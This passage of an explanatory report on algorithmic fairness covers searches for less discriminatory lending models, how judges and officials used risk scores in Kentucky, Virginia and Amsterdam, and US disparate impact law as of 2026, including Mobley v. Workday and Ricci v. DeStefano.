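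In practice the developer sees only measured gaps, and choosing the model with the smallest one makes its gap look smaller than it is. The guarantee still holds if this error does not shrink as the search continues, which Hays and colleagues consider a natural assumption.

They tried the rule on public data about income, employment and mortgages. After about 60 models, the true gain from another one had dropped to hundredths of a percent in every case, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough. They could calculate the true gain because they treated each dataset as the whole population. A lender cannot calculate it and would usually need more models to obtain the guarantee.

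The rule applies only to repeating one fixed procedure. A lender that has retrained the same model 450 times may still not have tried a different target or better data on group B. Hays and colleagues recommend shifting effort to such changes once retraining no longer brings worthwhile improvement. They add that a regulator could fairly criticise a firm that trains a million models when a hundred would have been enough.

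### Searching with limited data

A rejected applicant who wants to prove that an alternative exists may have neither the lender's data nor the computing power to train a comparable model. Cen and colleagues try to make the proof easier by estimating the frontier instead of building a model on it. They derive a formula for how the frontier shifts as models get larger and learn from more data. The applicant trains as few as seven small models, fits the formula to them and extrapolates to the size of the lender's model. If the lender's model lies far from the estimated frontier, there is room for a less discriminatory one.

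The claimant still needs some test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the size of the model and its training set. A company might hand these over more readily than the model itself. But the formula covers only one measure of performance and one of fairness (equal selection rates), and Cen and colleagues have tested it only on synthetic data. It is also unclear whether a court would accept a point on an extrapolated curve as an alternative that the company refused to adopt, since the point doesn't come with an actual model the company could have used.

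Because of selective labels, even the lender can't measure any model's accuracy on the people it refused. Liu and colleagues extend the search to this case. They count one model as better than another if it is at least as accurate for both groups and its gap in selection rates is no larger, with an improvement in at least one of these three measures. Any guess about the missing outcomes changes both the position of the current model and the frontier, so an analyst has to use the same guess for both.

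If approval depended only on recorded features and chance, the analyst can weight approved applicants to represent those who were refused. If the lender approved one in four applicants of a certain type, each approved applicant counts as four. Liu and colleagues use such weights to build a statistical test of whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The method requires that every type of applicant had some chance of approval, so it fails for a lender that refuses everyone below a fixed score. That lender would have to use Liu and colleagues' assumption-free method, described earlier, which may not give a clear answer. They are still preparing software and applications to real data.

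### How effective must an alternative be?

American authorities disagree about how well an alternative must perform. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) found that some courts require it to be "equally effective" or "equally valid", while the EEOC has suggested "comparably effective". Courts have also accepted that an alternative may involve some administrative costs. According to Hays and colleagues, the federal housing department stressed in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", but added in 2023 that an alternative does not fail merely because it costs somewhat more.

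Small differences in the standard can decide a case. When the lender approved the 80 people in group B who scored 0.35, it made 24 more errors, which lowered its accuracy from 80 to 78.8 percent. A model with these results would pass a standard that allows a loss of 2 percentage points but fail one that allows only 1.

Consumer protection law, by contrast, bans a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025) note in *Algorithmic UDAP* that disparate impact law largely lacks this balancing of injury against benefits. It therefore has no settled way to treat an alternative that removes a large disparity at a modest cost.

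People also disagree about what the alternative should improve. *Differential Validity in Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2025) criticises regulators and courts for looking almost entirely at differences in approval rates and loan terms. It argues that the law should also consider validity, meaning how accurately a model identifies creditworthy people in each group. Credit reports often contain less information about minority applicants, so a lender may fail to recognise the good borrowers among them. A search that measures only approval rates could make this worse. The lender could reach a ratio of 0.80 by approving 80 of the 600 refused people in group B at random, but only about 11 of those 80 would repay.

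Better predictions can also widen the gap in approvals, as they would have for Black applicants in the audit of fintech loans. *The Arity of Disparity* proposes managing this conflict by weighing equal outcomes against equal validity. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024), in *Modernizing Fair Lending*, simulate a lender that balances the two and would let regulators set the weights.

The choice among the invented models above depends heavily on the weights. If validity means equal true positive rates, the current model has a validity gap of zero and a selection gap of 20 points. Model 4 cuts the selection gap to 8 points, but it approves 75 percent of creditworthy people in group A and 87.5 percent in group B, a validity gap of 12.5 points. Model 4 has the lower weighted total if the selection gap receives more than 51 percent of the weight; otherwise the current model does. Weighing the two gaps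 makes the choice explicit, but someone still has to justify the weights. Measuring validity also requires repayment records, which take years to collect.

### How American lenders search

Several researchers who proposed a duty to search later studied what lenders do. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators from dozens of organisations in US consumer finance, where the law has banned discrimination in lending for about fifty years. Everyone they interviewed at an institution covered by that law described a compliance team.

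Lenders usually begin by rating each model's risk of discrimination. Models that directly affect consumers, such as those that approve or price loans, have the highest risk and get the most thorough tests. Reviewers then remove any features that record a protected characteristic, ask whether the others have an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, and check which are strongly correlated with group membership. Some lenders keep lists that mark features green if modelers may use them, yellow if they need more analysis, and red if modelers may not use them.

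For the riskiest models, teams calculate impact ratios, standardized mean differences and similar measures, and look for disparities that are both statistically and practically significant. One lawyer's institution instead compares the model's predictions with each group's past default rates, and considers the risk low if the predicted difference between groups is no larger than the historical one. This test can catch a model that exaggerates a group's risk, but a model with a very large disparity would still pass if past default rates differed by as much.

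If they find a disparity, most of the lenders look for an alternative model by a method called drop-one. They remove one feature, retrain the model, check the disparity, put the feature back and move on to the next. This made sense for formulas with a dozen features. In a model with hundreds, other features usually carry much the same information as the missing one, so the disparity barely changes. Several interviewees said the method no longer works. A few described much larger searches, in which the lender trains thousands of candidate models and chooses the fairest one whose performance is within 1 or 2 percent of the best.

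**Who may see the data.** Many lenders keep information about race and sex from the people who build models, because they fear that using it would count as disparate treatment. A separate team runs the tests, and at some lenders it does not share the results with the modelers. One engineer said that modelers were told to change a model but not what was wrong with it. At one institution, modelers can use an automatic tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race. The institution limits the number of runs, because someone who tried 150 versions could work out much of the hidden information. The limit should also reduce how much results are exaggerated when modelers choose among many models using one sample. Other lenders let engineers use group data to choose among finished models, but not to train them.

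**Conflicts with the business.** The fair lending team advises, but executives decide whether to adopt an alternative model. They may keep the original and accept the legal risk. They also decide, usually case by case, how much performance to give up, and many lenders will give up almost none. A vendor described modelers who would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 on a common measure of performance because the original scored 0.50. Another interviewee called these arguments "the source of half of my misery in life". Two interviewees saw a double standard, because lenders let a model's performance decline by several percent before retraining it but refuse a much smaller loss to reduce a disparity.

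Interviewees named examinations by regulators as the main reason for this work, well ahead of lawsuits. Financial regulators such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) can routinely inspect lenders even when they don't suspect discrimination, whereas the EEOC relies almost entirely on complaints from workers. One lawyer said their institution would not review its models at all without the legal risk, and documents its searches mainly to avoid an unpleasant examination.

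Regulators never specified which tests to run or how much performance a lender should give up to reduce a disparity. Some engineers used this freedom to try better methods, but it let other lenders do very little. One lawyer's bank often skips statistical tests for models that use ordinary credit data, because it expects it can justify those models as standard practice. When a lender wants to launch a model despite a disparity, it typically prepares a memo for the regulator explaining why no alternative was suitable. Several interviewees thought these memos were more about defending existing models than finding better ones. Lenders also tested mostly for race and sex because examiners seemed satisfied with that, although the law protects other characteristics.

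The study does not show how common each practice is, because the researchers recruited people partly through their own contacts, did not speak to anyone from smaller institutions or state regulators, and could not check what interviewees said about their employers. But the study gives strong reason to doubt that a legal duty to search would by itself produce serious searches, because even closely supervised lenders often stopped at drop-one.

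Regulation has also changed since the interviews. The CFPB has removed disparate impact from its lending rules and stopped basing bias examinations on statistics alone. Lenders can still face private lawsuits, but if the interviewees are right about what motivated the searches, many lenders now have much less reason to run them.

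## What happens to disparities once people use the predictions?

The disparity people experience can differ from the disparity in a model's output, because officials often decide how to use that output. Suppose the lender adopts the previous section's model, which approves 540 people in group A and 460 in group B, an impact ratio of 0.85. If loan officers then overrule 60 refusals in group A and 60 approvals in group B, the totals return to 600 and 400 and the ratio falls to 0.67. Decisions also affect who applies next and what information is recorded about them.

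### Bail in Kentucky

After an arrest in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013, a court officer answered 12 yes-or-no questions about the defendant, added up the points, and told a judge by phone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. The judge then spent a few minutes deciding whether to demand money for release. In June 2011 a new state law made release without money bail the recommendation for defendants with low or moderate risk, who made up about 90 percent of cases. The scoring stayed the same, and judges could override the recommendation with a reason as short as "flight risk".

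*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) examined more than 130,000 bail decisions from before and after a law introduced recommendations for low- and moderate-risk defendants. High-risk defendants, who never had a recommendation, served as the comparison group. Relative to them, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants, but by only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, judges had treated Black and white defendants at these risk levels about equally.

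If judges had followed every recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because more of them had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

Most of the racial difference in the law's effect came from differences between judges. When Albright compared Black and white defendants who had the same judge, the difference shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. In an invented example, a rural judge and an urban judge each released 30 percent of defendants without money bail before the law. After the law, the rural judge releases 60 percent and the urban judge 40 percent, and neither treats Black and white defendants differently. The law would still help white defendants more if a larger share of them appeared before the rural judge.

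| | White defendants released | Black defendants released |
|---|---|---|
| Rural judge | 540 of 900 | 60 of 100 |
| Urban judge | 120 of 300 | 120 of 300 |
| Both | 660 of 1,200 (55%) | 180 of 400 (45%) |

Albright suggests that the law made leniency safer for judges, who could blame the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime, and that this protection may have seemed weaker in more racially mixed places. The data don't establish this. Judges with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendations, but the relationship is no longer statistically significant after controlling for whether a county is rural.

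The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored before. Albright (2025), in a revised version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separates the two changes and estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the cut-off, down from 50 percent in the earlier version. The revised conclusions no longer cover race, but Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of the same law also found that white defendants benefited more because of regional differences between judges.

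Judges often overrode the recommendations. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation, but it rose by only 4, from 63 to 67 percent. Both rates include people who paid their bail. *Judging Risk* reports that a federal judge found that local judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from release recommendations as much as 66 percent of the time.

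### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using risk scores to sentence people for nonviolent felonies. The guidelines recommended alternatives to jail or prison for people with low scores, but judges made the final decision. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it, who had almost the same risk but a different recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Even so, fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one.

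Stevenson and Doleac also compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the scores were introduced. Total incarceration for nonviolent offenders did not change, because harsher treatment of people with high scores offset more lenient treatment of people with low ones. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Young defendants had high scores because age is a strong predictor of reoffending and one of the tool's inputs. Judges were often lenient with them anyway, in line with a long tradition of treating youth as a mitigating factor. The table compares the tool's actual effect on young defendants, relative to older ones, with the simulated effect if judges had followed every recommendation.

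| Effect on young defendants, relative to older ones | Actual | With full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +4 points | +15 points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that racial disparities changed across the state, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. But disparities grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence. Black defendants there became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than comparable white defendants, and their sentences became 17 percent longer, according to the Equal Justice Initiative. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a Black defendant who had the same score.

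Overriding the scores therefore protected one disadvantaged group and hurt another. In the published version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strictly following the scores would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young defendants.

### What simulations leave out

Simulations had suggested much larger benefits. In the best-known one, published in 2018, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues simulated using an algorithm to decide which defendants to detain before trial. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) quotes their finding that crime could fall by up to 24.7 percent with no change in the jailing rate, or the jailing rate could fall by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. Racial disparities could shrink at the same time.

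These figures are based on the assumption that courts follow the algorithm. If judges refuse to jail young people despite their high risk, as they often did in Virginia, part of the simulated gain will not occur. Stevenson and Doleac add that earlier research may have mistaken this leniency for prediction errors. Their evidence comes from sentencing, where a defendant's blame matters, whereas bail is supposed to depend only on public safety and appearance in court. They expect judges to be reluctant to jail the young in both settings, but they did not test this for bail.

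A simulation can also keep the number of people in jail fixed, while a real reform may change it. In Kentucky, the law recommended leniency for every score below 14. A cut-off of 4 would have matched how often judges were already lenient.

Some overrides improve on the algorithm. Narayanan cites a 2023 study in which 90 percent of judges did no better than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the other 10 percent made better predictions, apparently because they had information it lacked.

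### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Galdón-Clavell points out that independent evaluations of the systems governments use are rare. Amsterdam's welfare department gave reporters its model, code and test results, which provide an unusually detailed record. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, worked on the story with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker can send a suspicious application to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the person's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city started designing Smart Check, a model that would eventually replace the caseworker's first check. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors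 in a larger share of cases. It also knew the risks from the national government's hunt for childcare benefit fraud, which had used an algorithm and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

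The city judged fairness by the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the group's size. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
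| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures. They fared better on the last because the city had labelled about 60 percent of them as worth investigating, compared with 47 percent of Dutch applicants. Those labels may be biased, since they came from past investigations and the city admitted that they involved subjective judgement.

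In 2022 the city had experts recheck, without consequences for the applicants, applications that the model had flagged. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

The team corrected the model by reweighing its training data according to whether applicants had a Western nationality. The two groups' false positive shares became nearly equal, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the correction also widened the gap between the nationality groups in the share of flags that were wrong. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap widened too.

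The impossibility theorems rule out equality on all measures at once when base rates differ, but they don't imply that reducing one gap must widen another. A more accurate model could narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the case when it describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed.

In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that warranted investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

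The threshold probably explains the extra flags. More than half of the training cases warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of welfare recipients, so the share of suspicious cases was far higher in the training data than in the pilot. A higher threshold could have reduced the number of flags, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Chance may have contributed to the reversal. If the model had wrongly flagged 12.2 percent of 800 women and 10 percent of 800 men, women would have been 22 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the difference would not have been statistically significant (*z* = 1.4).

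Accounts differ on what people did during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' check, so the city could no longer compare the two. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed the same applications. According to the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, an official checked each flag before an investigation began, and staff could still refer applications the model had not flagged. Reviewers could have removed some of the model's disparity or added their own, so the pilot's figures for wrongful flags don't establish how many people in each group were investigated needlessly.

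Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. The team wanted about another year to improve it, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said that it would have been very difficult to justify a model with such a bias. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

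When the Smart Check pilot ended, applications went back to the caseworkers, whose decisions the city's analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals, so the disparity remained. The register lists the model as out of use but still describes it as more accurate than staff and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### When extra loans harm borrowers

Accepting more people from a group can also harm the group later, even if everyone follows the model's predictions. Lydia Liu, Sarah Dean and colleagues modelled this for lending in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). They assumed that a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after a default, and measured a lending rule's effect on a group by the change in the group's average score.

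Suppose a repaid loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and a default removes 150. The average change for a group is then:

(75 × loans repaid − 150 × defaults) / number of people in the group

The lender's original 400 loans in group B produce 320 repayments and 80 defaults, which together raise the group's average score by 12 points. The loans in the table are in addition to these 400.

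| Extra loans in group B | Repaid | Defaults | Effect of the extra loans on the average score | Effect of all loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | +12.0 |
| 80, to meet the four-fifths rule | 64 | 16 | +2.4 | +14.4 |
| 80, to meet the four-fifths rule | 40 | 40 | −3.0 | +9.0 |
| 200, to reach demographic parity | 40 | 160 | −21.0 | −9.0 |

Extra loans help group B only if more than two thirds of the new borrowers repay. When half repay, group B still gains from borrowing overall, but less than it would have without the extra loans. In the last row, group B ends up with a lower average score than it had before anyone borrowed. Lydia Liu and colleagues show that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each help a group or harm it, depending on how its members' chances of repayment are distributed.

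A single threshold can cause the same harm. The lender profits on average from loans to applicants with a 60 percent chance of repayment, but those applicants' credit scores fall by an average of 15 points. The model also leaves out what people do with the money. A loan that keeps a business open may help the borrower more than the lower credit score hurts them.

### How decisions change the next round of data

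If group B's credit scores fall, a lender that uses them will approve fewer of the group's members next time. Bail decisions can similarly affect later risk scores. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) notes that even a few days in jail can cost people their jobs, and that detained defendants are more likely to plead guilty. The Kentucky score added 2 points for an earlier misdemeanor conviction and 1 point for lacking a means of support. If detention led a defendant with a score of 4 to lose a job and plead guilty to a misdemeanor, that person could score 7 after another arrest and move from low to moderate risk without any change in character.

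Applicants also respond to the decisions. If half of the 600 people refused in group B give up and everyone else reapplies with the same result, the lender will approve 400 of 700, or 57 percent. Its impact ratio will rise from 0.67 to 0.95, although nobody new has received a loan. Repeated rejection by models from the same vendor could discourage people in the same way.

People who keep applying may learn what raises their scores. Narayanan describes a test of Retorio, a program that assesses job applicants on video. Adding a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face greatly raised the score. An applicant who hears of this can score higher without being better at the job. If the news spreads mainly within one group, a model that selected both groups at the same rate at launch will begin to favour that group.

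### Are error rates the wrong thing to compare?

Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on algorithmic fairness, now thinks that much of the field has been asking the wrong question. He considers asking whether a model by itself is fair "effectively a category error", because the model's error rates describe only one component, while people suffer or benefit from the whole organisation that uses it.

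Even if COMPAS had equal false positive rates for Black and white defendants, courts would still be jailing people for crimes they had not committed and might never commit, often on the basis of a score that is hard to challenge. Whether that is acceptable doesn't depend on race. Narayanan cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson that asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. Respondents considered even short jail stays so harmful that Stevenson and Mayson concluded no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detention.

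A hiring program that picked applicants at random would select every group at about the same rate and pass a bias audit, but be useless. Narayanan suspects that some products are not much better than random selection, and knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test whether its tool predicts job performance. Employers use such tools mostly for low-paid work, so the burden falls on poorer applicants. An audit of one employer's model won't detect that burden.

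Narayanan would rather researchers study how to design the whole process, including explanations, appeals and room for officials to use common sense. Human review costs money, and may cost more than a small gain in accuracy is worth. On this view, how large a disparity society should tolerate is a political question that can't be settled with a formula.

The Kentucky results support the main point, since the risk scores alone would not have predicted the racial gap that followed. But Albright found that gap by comparing groups, and researchers can compare final decisions across groups as easily as they can compare a model's output. The argument is therefore more a reason to examine decisions as well as the model's output than a reason to reject group comparisons.

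Comparing errors can also expose harms that other reviews miss. While Amsterdam was building Smart Check, its data protection officer, a personal data commission and Deloitte all approved the project. The city learned which groups the model wrongly flagged only when it counted mistakes separately for each group. The same count revealed the caseworkers' bias. Appeals would not easily have uncovered either pattern, because a woman who contests a needless investigation sees only her own file, not how often the city investigates men. Narayanan accepts part of this reply. Narayanan's textbook with Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt treats error rates as a meaningful warning sign but not as a constraint that a system must satisfy. Narayanan also credits the fairness movement with getting some systems changed or withdrawn, including Amazon's recruiting model.

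In 2022, Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory group that includes welfare recipients, argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent and that screening every applicant with an algorithm to find them was disproportionate. Equal error rates would not have settled this objection.

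## What does the law require, and does it allow corrections that use group membership?

As of December 2026, US law still bans unjustified disparate impact in employment, but federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing the ban. Job applicants can still sue, and some states have their own rules. An employer that sets different thresholds for different racial groups breaks federal law, even if it does so to reduce a disparity. Choosing the least discriminatory of several models that don't use group membership is easier to defend, although the Justice Department's latest arguments cast doubt on the legality of that too.

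### What has changed in Washington

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to stop using disparate impact liability wherever they lawfully could. The order overstates the law when it claims, in a passage quoted in a Justice Department press release, that the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. A plaintiff also has to identify the practice that caused the difference, and the employer can justify that practice.

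A president can direct agencies but cannot repeal a statute, so the protection left in each field depends on whether its ban on disparate impact comes from a statute.

| Field | Source of the ban | Can people still sue over disparate impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII, as Congress amended it in 1991 | Yes |
| Housing, including mortgages | The Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court read it in 2015 | Yes |
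| Other credit | Mainly a CFPB regulation, which the bureau has changed | Unclear |
| Schools and other programs with federal funding | Agency regulations | No, since a Supreme Court ruling in 2001 |

Only agencies could enforce the ban in the last row, so it ends when they withdraw their rules. The Justice Department withdrew its rule in December 2025. The Education Department followed in July 2026 and now treats a school policy as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

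The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the CFPB on 29 October 2026 over its new lending rules. Rouzer (2026) gives the plaintiffs' account in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The bureau dropped disparate impact and narrowed a ban on discouraging people from applying. That ban had stopped lenders from deliberately keeping branches and advertising out of Black neighbourhoods. If the lawsuit fails, a rejected borrower could still argue that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself covers disparate impact. The Act does not mention effects, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether it covers them.

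The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the same Act against many non-bank lenders, gave up disparate impact cases on 7 August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the agency argued such cases exceed its authority and in effect make companies base decisions on race.

In September 2025, the EEOC told its staff to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact. A worker must complain to the agency before suing under Title VII, but can sue once the agency closes the complaint. In October 2026, the EEOC also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

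The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the 1978 selection guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The federal personnel office has already removed references to the guidelines from its own rules, effective 31 July, though NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* describes the practical impact on private employers as limited. Withdrawing the four-fifths rule would change little in court, where judges already give more weight to significance tests. But the guidelines also set out how to show that a test predicts job performance, and if they were rescinded, an employer defending a hiring model would have no official substitute for that guidance.

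### Mobley v. Workday

The lawsuit against Workday is the main test of what private plaintiffs can still do. Derek Mobley filed it in 2023, claiming that the company's screening software rejected him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026).

Workday does not employ the people it screens, so the first dispute was whether discrimination law applied to it. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, let the disparate impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers who use its software, but dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim as a nationwide group.

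Two rulings in 2026 went mostly against the company. In March, Lin rejected its argument that the federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no disparate impact claim. Two federal appeals courts have read that law the way Workday does, but their rulings do not bind a court in California. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the second ruling, of 22 June:

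- California's discrimination law can apply even to people elsewhere who seek jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters.
- The plaintiffs may pursue a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in their employment history.
- A claim on behalf of Asian American applicants failed because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it.

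Workday replies that the claims are false and that its technology considers only qualifications, not traits such as race, age or disability. This is a good answer to a claim of disparate treatment but not to one of disparate impact, because a program that ignores those traits can still reject some groups more often, for example by rejecting everyone with a career gap. Workday also says it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups. No court has yet ruled on whether the software discriminates, and Lin has decided only which claims may continue.

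Much of the case would survive even if courts adopted the Justice Department's reading of Title VII. The department's Office of Legal Counsel expressly excluded age claims from its June 2026 opinion because the Constitution restricts distinctions based on age less strictly than those based on race. The disability and California claims rest on other statutes. But an employer can defeat the age claim by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and it need not consider less discriminatory alternatives.

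### Are algorithms easier to challenge than people?

Kim and Eisler think disparate impact law works better against algorithms than against human managers. A 2011 Supreme Court case supports their view. The Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart together over pay and promotion because thousands of managers had each used their own judgement. A model that applies one formula to everyone is the kind of common practice that those women could not identify.

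The advantage is smaller when a vendor builds many models. Pymetrics trained a separate model for each position, and Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact in only some of them. A plaintiff would have to prove a disparity for the right position, or persuade a court that the vendor's training method itself counts as the practice. Most of the applicants in the study also had no recorded race. Human involvement in hiring decisions also makes causation harder to prove, and Workday already insists that its tools do not make those decisions.

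Most applicants never get that far. Reuters notes that surveys put the share of US employers using AI tools in hiring above 80 percent, yet there has been little litigation, possibly because many applicants do not know that software screened them. Outside data may also become scarcer. The EEOC voted 2–1 on 21 July 2026 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and type of job, as Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reports. (The reports cover employees, not applicants, so they never showed selection rates.)

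Kim and Eisler are therefore probably right about a plaintiff who already has the model and the applicants' records. They acknowledge that getting the data is the main obstacle. Three years after Mobley sued, the court has not decided whether there is a disparity.

### State and city rules

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, is meant to make disparities public without a lawsuit. An employer that lets an automated tool replace or substantially assist its judgement must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios each year by sex, by race and by the two combined. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days in advance. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.4 complies if it publishes the figure.

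Few employers seem to publish audits or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool influences decisions enough for the law to apply, and outsiders cannot check. An employer with a poor ratio also has a reason to decide that the law does not apply, because publishing the ratio would give rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit.

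New York City has done little to check whether companies comply. According to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, the responsible city department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The department had received two complaints in two years.

Since October 2025, California's regulations have explicitly applied the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems. A court may consider whether an employer tested for bias, and how well. The regulations also require employers to keep the relevant records for four years, which could remove some of the obstacles that plaintiffs like Mobley face. New Jersey adopted disparate impact rules in December 2025 that cover employment, housing and credit, including decisions made with automated tools.

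Colorado passed the most far-reaching law in 2024. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including disparate impact. The legislature postponed it to June 2026 and then, before it took effect, replaced it with a law that applies from January 2027 and concentrates on notice, explanations and human review. President Trump had singled out the original law in a December 2025 order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

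### Ricci v. DeStefano

If an employer takes account of race when correcting a disparity, the correction can itself be disparate treatment. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano*.

In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave written and oral exams to firefighters who wanted to become lieutenants or captains.

| Exam | White candidates who passed | Black candidates who passed | Hispanic candidates who passed |
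|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

The impact ratios ranged from 0.34 to 0.59, all well below 0.8. No Black candidate ranked high enough to fill the posts then vacant. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact suit, and it promoted nobody. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued and won by five votes to four.

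1. The city threw out the results because of the race of the people who had done well, which is disparate treatment.
2. Fear of a disparate impact suit can excuse this only if the employer has a strong basis in evidence for thinking it would lose such a suit.
3. A large disparity is not enough, because an employer loses only if the test is not job related or if it refuses an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative.
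4. New Haven had no strong evidence of either.

An employer that uses a job-related model therefore cannot use a low impact ratio as a reason to overturn its results. But the Court also said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity, regardless of race. In this case, the firefighters had already studied for the exam, some at considerable expense, and legitimately expected the results to count.

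### Which corrections are lawful?

The methods for reducing a disparity differ in when they use group membership, and the legal risk differs accordingly.

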